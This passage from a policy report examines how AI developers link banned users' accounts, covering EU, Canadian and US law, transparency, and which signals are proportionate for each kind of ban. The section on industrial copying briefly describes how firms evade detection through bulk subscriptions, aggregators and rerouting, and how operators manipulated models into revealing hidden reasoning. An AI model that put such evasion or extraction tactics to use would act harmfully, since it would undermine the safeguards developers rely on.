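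Wikipedia's 90-day limit on keeping network data is harder to copy because it suits vandals, most of whom come back soon. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025. Under that limit, it would have deleted the network data from her first account by late September, more than four months before the shooting. A search at sign-up could still have found her if she returned quickly, as the families say she did, but a search prompted by something she wrote in January could not have used that data. A developer could keep data longer after a ban for violence and apply the short limit to people who missed an age check or signed up from an unsupported country.

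Developers could easily keep logs like Wikipedia's, which would record who looked up which accounts and why, without exposing any more user data. But a company's managers may have good reasons to tolerate excessive searching, especially after a scandal about a user they missed. The Croatian case suggests that someone outside the group should read a sample of the logs. An AI developer has no community of volunteers to do this, so it would have to pay someone and give them access.

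The graded responses on Reddit and Twitch also suit AI services, but a temporary restriction disrupts a chatbot user more. Twitch can hold back a suspected evader's message and still let them watch the stream, whereas an AI company that suspends a programmer's account while it investigates may stop their work for the day. The company would come closer to Twitch's approach if it switched off only the features related to the original ban. For example, someone who resembles a banned fraudster could lose only bulk email tools until a reviewer had looked at the match.

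## What the law requires developers to disclose

Most of the safeguards that Wikipedia and Twitch give people suspected of ban evasion are voluntary. AI developers operating in the European Union have less choice, because data protection law gives users rights over the evidence that links their accounts. Legislators did not write that law with account linking in mind, so it is often unclear how it applies. Users in most of the United States can demand much less from developers.

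### When the GDPR allows linking

The GDPR covers information about anyone a company can single out, even if the company doesn't know their name. A device fingerprint is therefore usually personal data, as is a score estimating whether two accounts share an owner. A developer needs a legal basis to use either.

The most likely ground is legitimate interest under Article 6. The developer must have a lawful interest, the linking must be necessary for it, and the users' interests must not outweigh it. The law's preamble recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary. Fraud prevention plainly covers a reseller who pays with stolen cards. Someone who returns after missing an age-check deadline has not defrauded anyone, though the developer still has an interest in enforcing its rules.

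Necessity is the harder test to meet. Comparing new phone numbers with those of banned users requires little data and rarely links unrelated people. A developer would struggle to show that it needed to compare every new customer's writing with that of every banned user, because this would mean analysing millions of private conversations and, at the error rates Patel and colleagues measured, would miss almost all returning users. The developer would have a better case for comparing the writing on two accounts that already share a device, especially if it had banned the first over a planned attack.

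The GDPR also generally bars a company from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. To judge compatibility, the company must consider how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect people. It is therefore much easier to justify recognising banned users by phone numbers collected to prevent mass sign-ups than by passports submitted to prove age. A developer can avoid much of this problem by stating both purposes when it collects the data, but Anthropic has promised to use identity documents only to confirm who the user is.

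The EU's ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, also restricts device fingerprinting. It requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. Checking for banned users may not qualify for this exception, because a person who asks for a chatbot has not obviously asked for that check, though a developer could argue that security is part of any service.

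### What users can find out

Developers must tell users why they collect data, on what legal ground, who receives it, and how long they will keep it or how they will decide that. Article 13, which covers data collected from the user, does not require developers to list the signals they use to link accounts. Article 14, which covers data from other sources, requires them to disclose the categories of data and where they came from. A user whose email address OpenAI received in a warning from another company could therefore have a stronger right to notice than one whose laptop OpenAI fingerprinted itself. Developers can withhold the Article 14 notice if it would seriously undermine the purpose of the processing.

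Users can learn more by asking for a copy of their data under Article 15. The company normally has a month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. The copy should include opinions about the user as well as facts. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a note that an account probably belongs to a banned user is personal data about the account holder.

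Banned users may also use these requests to prepare an appeal. In 2023 the court ruled for a patient who wanted his dental records so he could bring a claim against his dentist, and held that he did not have to give a reason. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection, which could make it harder to use requests to prepare an appeal.

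The right has limits. After a false match, the developer must also protect the privacy of the other account's owner, and it may withhold trade secrets. Neither reason justifies withholding everything. For example, a developer could usually disclose that the match involved a payment card without naming the other cardholder.

nextfav, the user who filed a GDPR request over an OpenAI ban, reported that it brought no explanation. They had used a publicly posted coupon code for a business subscription the day before the ban and could only guess whether that mattered. The post does not show what data, if any, OpenAI supplied.

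A wrongly linked user could also demand a correction, because personal data must be accurate. A company that corrects an error must normally tell anyone it shared the data with, which would help someone whose details had spread to other AI services. But the user's case depends on what the developer recorded. If the accounts belong to a brother and sister, "same owner as the banned account" is false. "13% chance of the same owner" may have been a reasonable estimate, and it does not become false when the siblings prove who they are, so they would have to argue that it is out of date.

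### Bans without human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

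Whether closing a chatbot account is significant enough probably depends on the user. A programmer whose business depends on the service has a much stronger claim than someone who loses a free account and opens one with a competitor. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied the rule to Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after automated fraud checks, and found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. Banning a paying chatbot customer is less serious than taking away someone's job, but the court's reasoning about token human review would apply equally to a developer whose staff approve every match.

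In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A developer therefore could not avoid Article 22 simply by buying its match scores from a fraud-prevention company, and the supplier might have duties of its own.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court considered how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the check had used and how, in terms she could understand. The company did not have to hand over its algorithm, and a formula would not have been an adequate explanation. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

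For a linked account, that could mean telling the user, "We closed your account mainly because its payment card matched one on a banned account. Without that match, we would have left it open." This explanation is far more useful than a reference to unspecified activity, and it does not reveal the threshold or the weight of each signal.

The company in that case also claimed that the information was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude trade secrets from access. A developer can still protect its detection rules, but a regulator or court must be able to check whether the secrecy is justified.

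The right to an explanation is clearest for solely automated decisions. A developer that adds a real human reviewer may therefore owe the user less information about a decision, even though the review makes its decisions better. The user would still have the ordinary right to a copy of their data.

### Typing patterns and writing style

The GDPR defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics" that allows or confirms their unique identification. A company that uses such data to identify someone cannot rely on legitimate interest alone. It needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or a specific law, and a banned user who wants to return unnoticed will not consent.

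Typing rhythm, meaning how long someone holds each key and pauses between keys, probably counts as biometric data. European data protection authorities gave keystrokes as an example of such data as early as 2007. A developer could record typing rhythm in its own app or website, but not from API requests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it does this.

Whether writing style counts as biometric data is less certain, and no ruling from the Court of Justice settles it. Writing is a behaviour, and turning it into an embedding is technical processing, so the dispute is over whether style can uniquely identify a person. The results of Patel and colleagues suggest that it rarely singles out an ordinary chatbot user, but Desai and colleagues found that the newest models can recognise some prolific writers. The same technique might therefore produce biometric data about a well-known academic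 but not about someone who has never published anything.

Regulators generally treat singling someone out as identification, even without a name, so a developer would have a weak argument that linking two pseudonymous accounts does not identify anybody. Writing style probably falls outside the definition for most chatbot users now, but the case for including it becomes stronger as models get better at recognising authors.

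The subjects people discuss may be a bigger legal problem than their writing style. The GDPR gives similar protection to data about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that this includes data that reveals such things indirectly. If a system links two accounts because both mention the same rare illness, it is using health data. A developer could exclude these subjects, but they often make a person recognisable.

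### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry, store or help people find information online. Several of its duties would help a wrongly banned user, but many apply only to certain kinds of service. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a hosting service stores information at a user's request, and an online platform also makes that information available to the public. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites.

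According to Hajdari's (2026) *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, a first for an AI chatbot. The threshold for this designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must meet the additional obligations by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

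The designation does not settle the status of ordinary conversations. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but designated it only as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its EU user base. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives user numbers only for search.

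In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is also a hosting service, because users supply their prompts and expect to find them in their chat history. Other scholars have objected that the model, not the user, writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this objection for the model's answers, but not for the stored prompts. They also consider custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users can build and publish, an online platform. Private prompts would not qualify because nobody publishes them.

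| Duty under the DSA | Services covered | Does it reach ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain moderation rules and tools in the terms | All intermediary services | Yes, at least for search |
| Publish moderation reports, including error rates | All but small firms | Yes, at least for search |
| Give reasons for a suspension | Hosting services | Only if stored prompts or custom GPTs count as hosting |
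| Report suspected threats to life | Hosting services | Only if stored prompts or custom GPTs count as hosting |
| Handle complaints, accept outside dispute settlement, suspend repeat offenders | Online platforms, except small firms | Perhaps for custom GPTs, but not private chats |
| Assess systemic risks, undergo audits, give researchers data | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, from January 2027 |

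The duty to give reasons would matter most to someone banned because their account was linked to a banned one. A hosting service must describe the facts it relied on, say whether it used automated means and explain which rule the user broke. The explanation must be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision. A notice that mentions only "activity" that OpenAI's policies do not permit would fall well short of that standard.

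Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, OpenAI could argue that this duty does not cover ban evasion. Article 17 applies when a company acts because information the user provided is illegal or breaks its terms, and a link between accounts concerns who the user is. But the company usually banned the original account over something the user wrote, and under the same article the duty applies "regardless of why or how" the company imposed the restriction. Applying the duty to ban evasion fits the law's purpose better, but the text does not settle the matter. Deceptive high-volume commercial content is exempt, so resellers who use bulk accounts for spam may not be entitled to reasons.

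Online platforms have stricter duties. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and cannot decide them using automation alone. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body at little or no cost. That body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases, but its decision does not bind the company. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer a similar independent review. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, someone who loses an account over a published custom GPT could go to such a body, but someone banned over a private conversation could not.

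The DSA does not require account linking. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content", after a warning and for a reasonable period. Platforms must also consider how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the user intended. The article does not require them to find a suspended user's other accounts or stop that user from opening a new one.

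Hosting services must contact the authorities when they suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The crime does not have to be imminent, which makes this a lower threshold than the "credible and imminent" risk that OpenAI applied in June 2025. This duty applies only to what a company already knows, so it would not have obliged OpenAI to look for a second account.

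The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires less disclosure from smaller services. Anthropic says that its EU user numbers for the six months to October 2025 were well below 45 million, so the DSA's audit and risk assessment requirements don't apply to it. Its transparency report for May to December 2025 covers Claude.ai, but Anthropic says that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA.

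### Error rates in transparency reports

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose false matches. Companies must describe the automated tools they use for moderation and publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The definition of moderation includes suspending accounts over prohibited content, so a tool that finds a banned user's new account arguably counts as a moderation tool.

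A company may still be able to comply without revealing much about linking. It could report a single error rate covering both its linking tool and its classifiers that detect abuse images and spam. If the classifiers make a million decisions and the linking tool makes 5,000, the combined rate would hardly change even if most of the links were wrong.

OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers automated tools and redress, and accompanies standard templates that the EU introduced to make companies' reports comparable. Most companies report once a year and very large services every six months, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. More frequent reports would help only if companies reported account links separately from their other decisions.

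### Canada

In the Tumbler Ridge case, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies, its practices and its applications' interactions with Jesse Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply, according to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information.

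OpenAI then asked the British Columbia Supreme Court to review the order, and the commissioner announced the challenge on 27 October (OIPC, *Newsroom*). In September, Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had also refused to give the provincial government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A California judge has since ordered the release of most of those records in the lawsuits against the company.

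The commissioner may learn little about account linking even if OpenAI loses. The investigation concerns whether ChatGPT used personal data appropriately in its replies, including whether those replies could have influenced someone's behaviour. Documents about OpenAI's policies might explain why it missed the second account, but that failure is not the investigation's stated subject. The case matters more as a test of whether a provincial regulator can make a foreign AI developer show how it handled one user.

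Canada's federal law on companies' use of personal data, PIPEDA, lets people request their data but allows a company to withhold confidential commercial information. It also allows, but does not require, a company to disclose personal data without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Quebec goes further by requiring a company to tell people when it makes a decision about them solely by automated means and, if they ask, to give the reasons and main factors behind it. Unlike the GDPR, Quebec's rule applies even when the decision has no significant effect.

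Bill C-27, a federal bill that would have introduced a right to an explanation, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. In May 2026 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia published the findings of an investigation into OpenAI. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises them. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that the commissioners concluded the company had broken privacy law and called for significant legal changes. By then the government had begun reviewing the Privacy Act, but that law governs federal institutions rather than private companies.

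### The United States

No general federal law requires an AI developer to explain a ban, offer an appeal or publish its error rates. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company misleads people. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million after it collected phone numbers and email addresses for account security and also used them to target advertising. A developer could face a similar case if it promised to use phone numbers only for verification and then used them for something else, though the risk would be much lower if it had promised nothing.

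About 20 states have general privacy laws, which usually give people access to their data but make exceptions for security and fraud prevention. California's law is among the strongest. Its attorney general concluded in 2022 that residents can ask for the inferences a company has drawn about them, though not for its trade secrets. Residents should therefore be able to ask for an inference that they own a banned account. California's new rules on automated decisions cover areas such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare, so they would not normally apply to losing a chatbot account.

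States define biometric data differently. California includes "keystroke patterns or rhythms" if they contain identifying information. Illinois lets people sue for $1,000 or $5,000 under its biometric law, but the law covers only eye scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hands or faces. It expressly excludes writing samples, so it doesn't cover stylometry.

The Illinois law applies to face templates from identity checks. A company that collects them must get written consent, publish a retention schedule, and delete each template once it has served its purpose or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. A developer therefore could not keep an Illinois resident's face template on a permanent list of banned users.

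US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse once they know about it. Federal law imposes no equivalent duty to report a user who seems to be planning a shooting. One question in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits is whether OpenAI had such a duty under California law.

### What developers publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose far less about how they link accounts than about bans in general. Anthropic has been the most open about the signals it uses, but it has not said which of the signals it used against organised campaigns it also uses to check ordinary new customers.

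Retention periods are also hard to compare. Under rules Anthropic published in 2025, it could keep conversations for up to two years if its systems had flagged them as violations, and the scores from those systems for up to seven years. It did not give a separate period for banned users' device and payment data. Google says it may keep some data longer than usual to prevent fraud and abuse, but this statement applies across its services and does not cover what happens to data after a ban from its chatbot, Gemini.

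| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals used for linking | Not disclosed | Disclosed for some organised campaigns | Not disclosed for Gemini |
| Retention after a ban | No time limit given for phone numbers | Up to two years for flagged conversations and seven for scores (2025 rules) | General exception for fraud and abuse |
| False-match rate | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; publishes appeals and reversals | Not disclosed |
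| Police referrals | More than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, with no breakdown | No total for threats of violence | No total for Gemini |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 5,005 pieces of content reported to the US child exploitation clearing house in the second half of 2025, and links to separate reports on governments' requests for data. These requests differ from referrals because the authorities start them. Readers cannot work out from these numbers how often Anthropic contacts the police about a user on its own initiative.

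### Secrecy and disclosure

Developers could object that anything they publish will help people evade bans. This concern is serious when the published rules are precise. For example, if a developer announced that it ignores any network that more than 50 accounts use, resellers would move to busy networks.

But secrecy about detection methods works least well against resellers. A reseller with thousands of accounts can open 100 with one card and 100 with separate cards, see which get banned, and repeat the test with devices, phone numbers and networks. A person with one account cannot run these tests, and an innocent person has no reason to. Keeping every method secret therefore leaves wrongly banned users knowing less about detection than professional evaders do.

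Developers could disclose many useful facts that would give evaders almost no help. Anyone trying to return already suspects that developers check cards, phones and devices, so naming these categories reveals little. A developer could also publish how many accounts it closed because they were linked to a banned user, how many of those closures a person reviewed, and what share an audit found to be wrong. Publishing the false-match rate would not help evaders, because it describes people who were not evading a ban.

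The share of returning banned users that a developer catches is more sensitive. If OpenAI announced that it catches one in ten, some banned users would conclude that returning was worth a try. This figure is better suited to a confidential audit, although the public would then have to trust the auditor to judge whether the system catches enough people to justify searching everyone.

Publishing retention periods helps patient evaders, who can wait until the developer deletes their data. Few banned users seem to wait that long, at least on Wikipedia, where Niverthi and colleagues found that the median evader returned in under five days. Announcing a limit of one or two years would therefore probably help few evaders. If a company cannot give a fixed period, the GDPR lets it publish the criteria it uses to set the period instead, so it could say that it keeps data longer after a ban for violence.

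From January 2027, the DSA will require OpenAI to pay for independent audits of ChatGPT, in which auditors can examine information the public cannot see. Approved researchers will also be able to request data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a system related to search, which would bring it into OpenAI's risk assessment. If OpenAI and the Commission take a narrower view, the auditors may check only the search function and not how the company links accounts. OpenAI could avoid a dispute over scope by asking the auditors to test a random sample of its account links and publishing the error rate.

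## When linking users is justified, and how its uses spread

A developer can comply with all of these laws and still link accounts more than it should. People disagree about how much linking is justified, partly because they weigh privacy and safety differently, and partly because nobody outside the companies knows how many dangerous users linking catches.

### The case for linking

If a banned user needs only a new email address to open another account, they can return within minutes. Unless the developer looks for returning users, a ban mainly stops people who weren't very determined. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, published in September 2025, more than four months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said that some people it had banned for illegal activities tried to return with new accounts, and that its investigations team watched for them.

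A developer can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but some of the harm a returning user can do, such as murder, is irreversible. This justifies accepting some false matches in the most serious cases, but not an unlimited number, because most people who write alarming things to a chatbot never attack anyone.

The developer may also be the only one able to see a pattern. Someone might ask about ammunition on one account and about the layout of a school on another. A relative or teacher may know the person is in distress but cannot read the chats, and the police will not see them unless someone makes a report.

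Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI hard after the shooting. According to O'Leary, Solomon and three colleagues told the company that no community should have to face such a tragedy, and asked it for direct contacts with the police. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes. The government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and set up crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. A company with that duty would have an obvious reason to check whether it had already banned a new user over violence.

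### The case against linking

To find a few hundred people, a developer has to compare every new user with them. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected to this kind of reasoning soon after the shooting. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* argues that making AI companies responsible for reporting private conversations would encourage "heightened corporate surveillance". Geist also expected the same standard to spread to email, text messages and documents stored online. He accepted that companies need to monitor for abuse, and thought that in hindsight OpenAI should have reported the account. He proposed requiring companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of reports they make each year.

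The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF, 2026), a Canadian civil liberties group, warned that proposals made after the shooting could put Canadians' private conversations with AI under state surveillance.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, makes a similar argument about police access to chat logs. It points out that people ask chatbots how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest or escape an abusive partner. Both EFF and Geist were writing about the police rather than ban evasion, but account linking makes these records more revealing. For example, it can connect the account someone uses for work to the one they use to ask about a violent husband.

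Linking users by writing style carries a further risk, because people cannot replace their style as they can a password or a phone number. If thieves stole a developer's numerical profiles of its users' writing, and could run the software that produced them, they could compare the profiles with anonymous posts elsewhere. The victims would remain exposed for as long as they wrote in much the same way.

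People with good reasons to use a pseudonym lose the most when companies link accounts to their owners. In the first half of 2026, Reddit resisted four grand jury subpoenas for information about users who had criticised US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (Whittaker, 2026, *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government*). Reddit judged that the First Amendment appeared to protect what they had written. Those users' anonymity depended on Reddit's willingness to resist. Users depend less on a company's willingness to resist when it knows less about who owns each account.

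The case against linking is weaker for an ordinary customer with a single account in their own name. The developer already has that person's conversations and scans them for abuse, so comparing their phone number with a short list of banned users' numbers reveals little more about them.

### Whether people hold back when someone is watching

EFF predicts that without privacy protections, users would be "chilled", meaning they would avoid legitimate subjects for fear of the consequences. The best evidence of this effect comes from after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US government monitored the internet.

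Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles over 32 months. Views fell by roughly 20–30% after the revelations, depending on the calculation, and a comparison group of less sensitive articles did not show the same drop. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked people to rate how likely each of 282 search terms was to get them into trouble with the US government, then studied Google searches for those terms in 11 countries. Searches for the riskier terms fell by only about two points on Google's 100-point index. Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, so other news in those months could explain part of the change.

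In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a Facebook post about US air strikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made people less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular, mainly if they considered the monitoring justified.

All three studies are about governments. People may worry less about a company that looks for banned users, at least until it reports someone to the police.

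Chatbot users often seem to forget that they could be watched. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they told a chatbot more when it seemed empathetic, and some talked about grief and trauma. Most did nothing to protect their privacy, although some restricted what they said. In an experiment for *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic, and the results confirmed that people tend to reveal more than they need to. When an AI tool helped participants edit their transcripts afterwards, they removed some identifying details.

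Privacy reminders appear to make some users more cautious. This happened with at least seven participants in a small study, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), after a privacy panel drew attention to what they were disclosing. One said they had started removing or faking private details in their prompts.

Account linking may have little effect on what people say until a widely reported case makes them think about it. A developer could measure the effect by explaining its linking system to a random half of a group of volunteers, then comparing how often each half brings up health, sex or politics.

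### Testing whether linking is proportionate

Courts in many countries use proportionality tests to decide whether a government may limit people's rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, gives definitions that also suit account linking. A law is arbitrary if it has no rational connection to its purpose, and overbroad if it captures some conduct unrelated to that purpose. It is grossly disproportionate if its effects are "completely out of sync" with the purpose. A search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary.

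The Charter binds governments rather than AI developers, but a developer could apply much the same test to each signal it uses to link accounts. The signal should be effective at finding the people the developer is looking for, and necessary because ordinary monitoring would miss them. There should be no less intrusive signal that would work, and the benefit should justify the harm to everyone else. Whether a signal meets these conditions depends heavily on why the developer banned the user.

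### Planned violence

Suppose a developer compares a million new users with 1,000 people it has banned over violence, which makes a billion pairs. Phone numbers and payment cards would produce few false matches. If a device fingerprint matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, as in the earlier example, it alone would produce about 100,000 false matches. A writing-style test that wrongly matched 1% of pairs would produce ten million, or ten for every new user.

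Phone numbers, cards and email addresses therefore pass the test as ways to search for these users. Device fingerprints pass only when combined with other evidence. Writing style fails as a way to search, but a reviewer could reasonably compare the writing on two accounts that other evidence has already connected. Requiring a passport from every new user also fails, because it would turn away many innocent people and catch few returning banned users.

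Linking users is necessary here because ordinary monitoring can miss a person who disguises their questions as fiction. Anonymous credentials would be less intrusive, but no major developer uses them to enforce bans, and they could leave the police unable to identify the user.

The benefit of linking users is very uncertain, and developers have not published the real figures. As an invented example, suppose that linking finds 1,000 people a year who have returned after a ban over violence, that one in 1,000 of them would otherwise kill someone, and that a police referral would stop a tenth of those attacks. Linking would then prevent one attack every ten years. Many people would think that worthwhile if it meant that trained staff read the conversations of 5,000 innocent people a year, but far fewer would if it meant that the police visited all 5,000.

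A referral can have severe consequences even when the link between accounts is not in doubt. In 2026 OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry, according to a news report that Rijo describes. The authorities accused him of discussing plans with ChatGPT over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but the farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and says that OpenAI supplied only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

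If a developer refers a user to the police partly because of a second account, it should provide enough context for investigators to judge both the messages and the link between the accounts. Otherwise, they might treat a 75% match as an established fact.

### Child abuse material

OpenAI bans anyone who tries to upload or generate child sexual abuse material and reports them to the US clearing house for such reports. It wants businesses that build products on its models to look for repeat offenders too. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* suggests that these businesses use usernames, email addresses and device IDs to ban offenders permanently, and that they keep records in case the police ask for them.

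The hash-matching software that finds known images will also catch a returning user who uploads another known image, even if the developer doesn't know who the user is. Linking accounts helps more when the user writes requests or uploads new material. It can also help the authorities connect a second account under a false name to a first one with a real payment card.

Email addresses, phone numbers, cards and confirmed file matches pass the test, and a device match justifies a review. Conversation topics do not pass it, because abuse survivors, therapists and content moderators all have reasons to discuss the subject. A developer should never report someone for this offence only because their account resembles an offender's. Few accusations do more damage, and the person's name may remain in a police file after the developer corrects its mistake.

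A company can also be wrong that a user broke its rules. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had closed the account of a father who had photographed his young son's genitals for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. If an AI developer made the same mistake and searched for related accounts, it might ban the boy's mother as well.

OpenAI also asks business customers to send a "safety identifier", a code that stays the same for each of their users. This lets OpenAI single out one abusive user without learning their name, and the business can ban that user without everyone else losing access. OpenAI recommends making the code by hashing the user's email address or username. But if two businesses hashed the same address in the same way, they would produce the same code, and OpenAI could follow that person from one product to another. Each business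 can prevent this by adding its own secret before hashing.

### Industrial copying

Chinese companies have repeatedly regained access to US models. In June Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

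*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes how such companies avoid detection. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams, send requests through aggregators that hide details about the user, and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one.

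Signals from any single account are therefore unreliable. Shared payment methods, common infrastructure and coordinated traffic work better. They also pass the test, because they reveal a business operation without exposing much about any one person. Requiring a large customer to prove its corporate identity passes too. Analysing individual writing styles fails, since many prompts come from scripts or from a reseller's unsuspecting customers. Anthropic did more than it needed to for a ban when it identified individual researchers, although that may have helped establish who was responsible.

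Developers can also protect their models without knowing who is using them. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described how operators had manipulated ChatGPT's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, the internal record a model makes while working through a task. If OpenAI can stop its models from revealing this reasoning to any user, it has less need to work out which accounts are connected.

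The goal of keeping these companies out also looks less clear than the agencies' warning suggests. 台灣產經新聞網 cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI replied that it prohibits access from China but lets some companies with Chinese ownership use its services from supported locations. Intrusive searches of ordinary users' accounts would be hard to justify as a way to exclude companies that can buy similar access openly.

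### Subscription limits

OpenAI now limits how many paid accounts people can have on one card or device. Counting the subscriptions on a card is effective and barely intrusive, because the company has to process the payment anyway. Counting accounts on a device is harder to justify, since families and small offices share computers. OpenAI could protect its revenue without knowing which accounts belong to the same person, by capping how much each account can use or by changing its prices.

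Linking users by writing style, conversation topics or passports clearly fails the test here, because the company loses at most some subscription revenue. It should refuse the extra subscription rather than close the accounts a person already has, and it should not add that person's card and laptop to the list it uses to find dangerous users.

| Reason for the ban | Signals that pass | Signals that fail |
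|---|---|---|
| Planned violence | Phone, card and email; device with other evidence; style only on pairs already matched | Style searches of all users; passports for everyone |
| Child abuse material | Confirmed file matches; phone, card and email; device for review | Conversation topics; style |
| Industrial copying | Shared payments, infrastructure and coordinated traffic; company checks | Individual writing style |
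| Subscription limits | Card counts | Style, topics and passports; device matches as grounds for closing accounts |

### Moving to another model

A banned user can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No developer can close their account or read what they write. Critics can therefore argue that linking sacrifices everyone's privacy to catch only the people too careless to switch.

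There is some evidence that determined groups use several services. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that the people whose activity it disrupted increasingly appeared to use more than one company's models. The returning influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for other companies' video generators.

But this group and Van Rootselaar both came back to ChatGPT even though they had alternatives. People may return because they find a service convenient or have grown attached to it. Running a large model privately also takes expensive hardware and some skill, though renting access to one is cheap. Linking can work against people who would rather return than use an alternative.

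The objection is much stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others. Someone who wants fake news articles can get them from many models, and someone making abuse images can run an image generator at home, where no AI developer will see the images. But a company that wants to copy Claude can't use an open-weight model instead.

Developers have reason to think carefully before closing the account of someone who may be planning violence, because if that person moves to a model on their own computer, the developer loses its only chance to notice the plan and report it. OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately after a bannable offence. In the few cases where it finds that someone banned over violence has returned, it should first decide whether to call the police, and then close the new account.

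### New offences on the list

A developer that builds a system to link the accounts of murderers and child abusers can use it for almost any other purpose with little extra work. The spread of a system from its original purpose to others is called function creep. The developer has already collected the phone numbers and trained the staff, so adding another offence may only require changing a setting.

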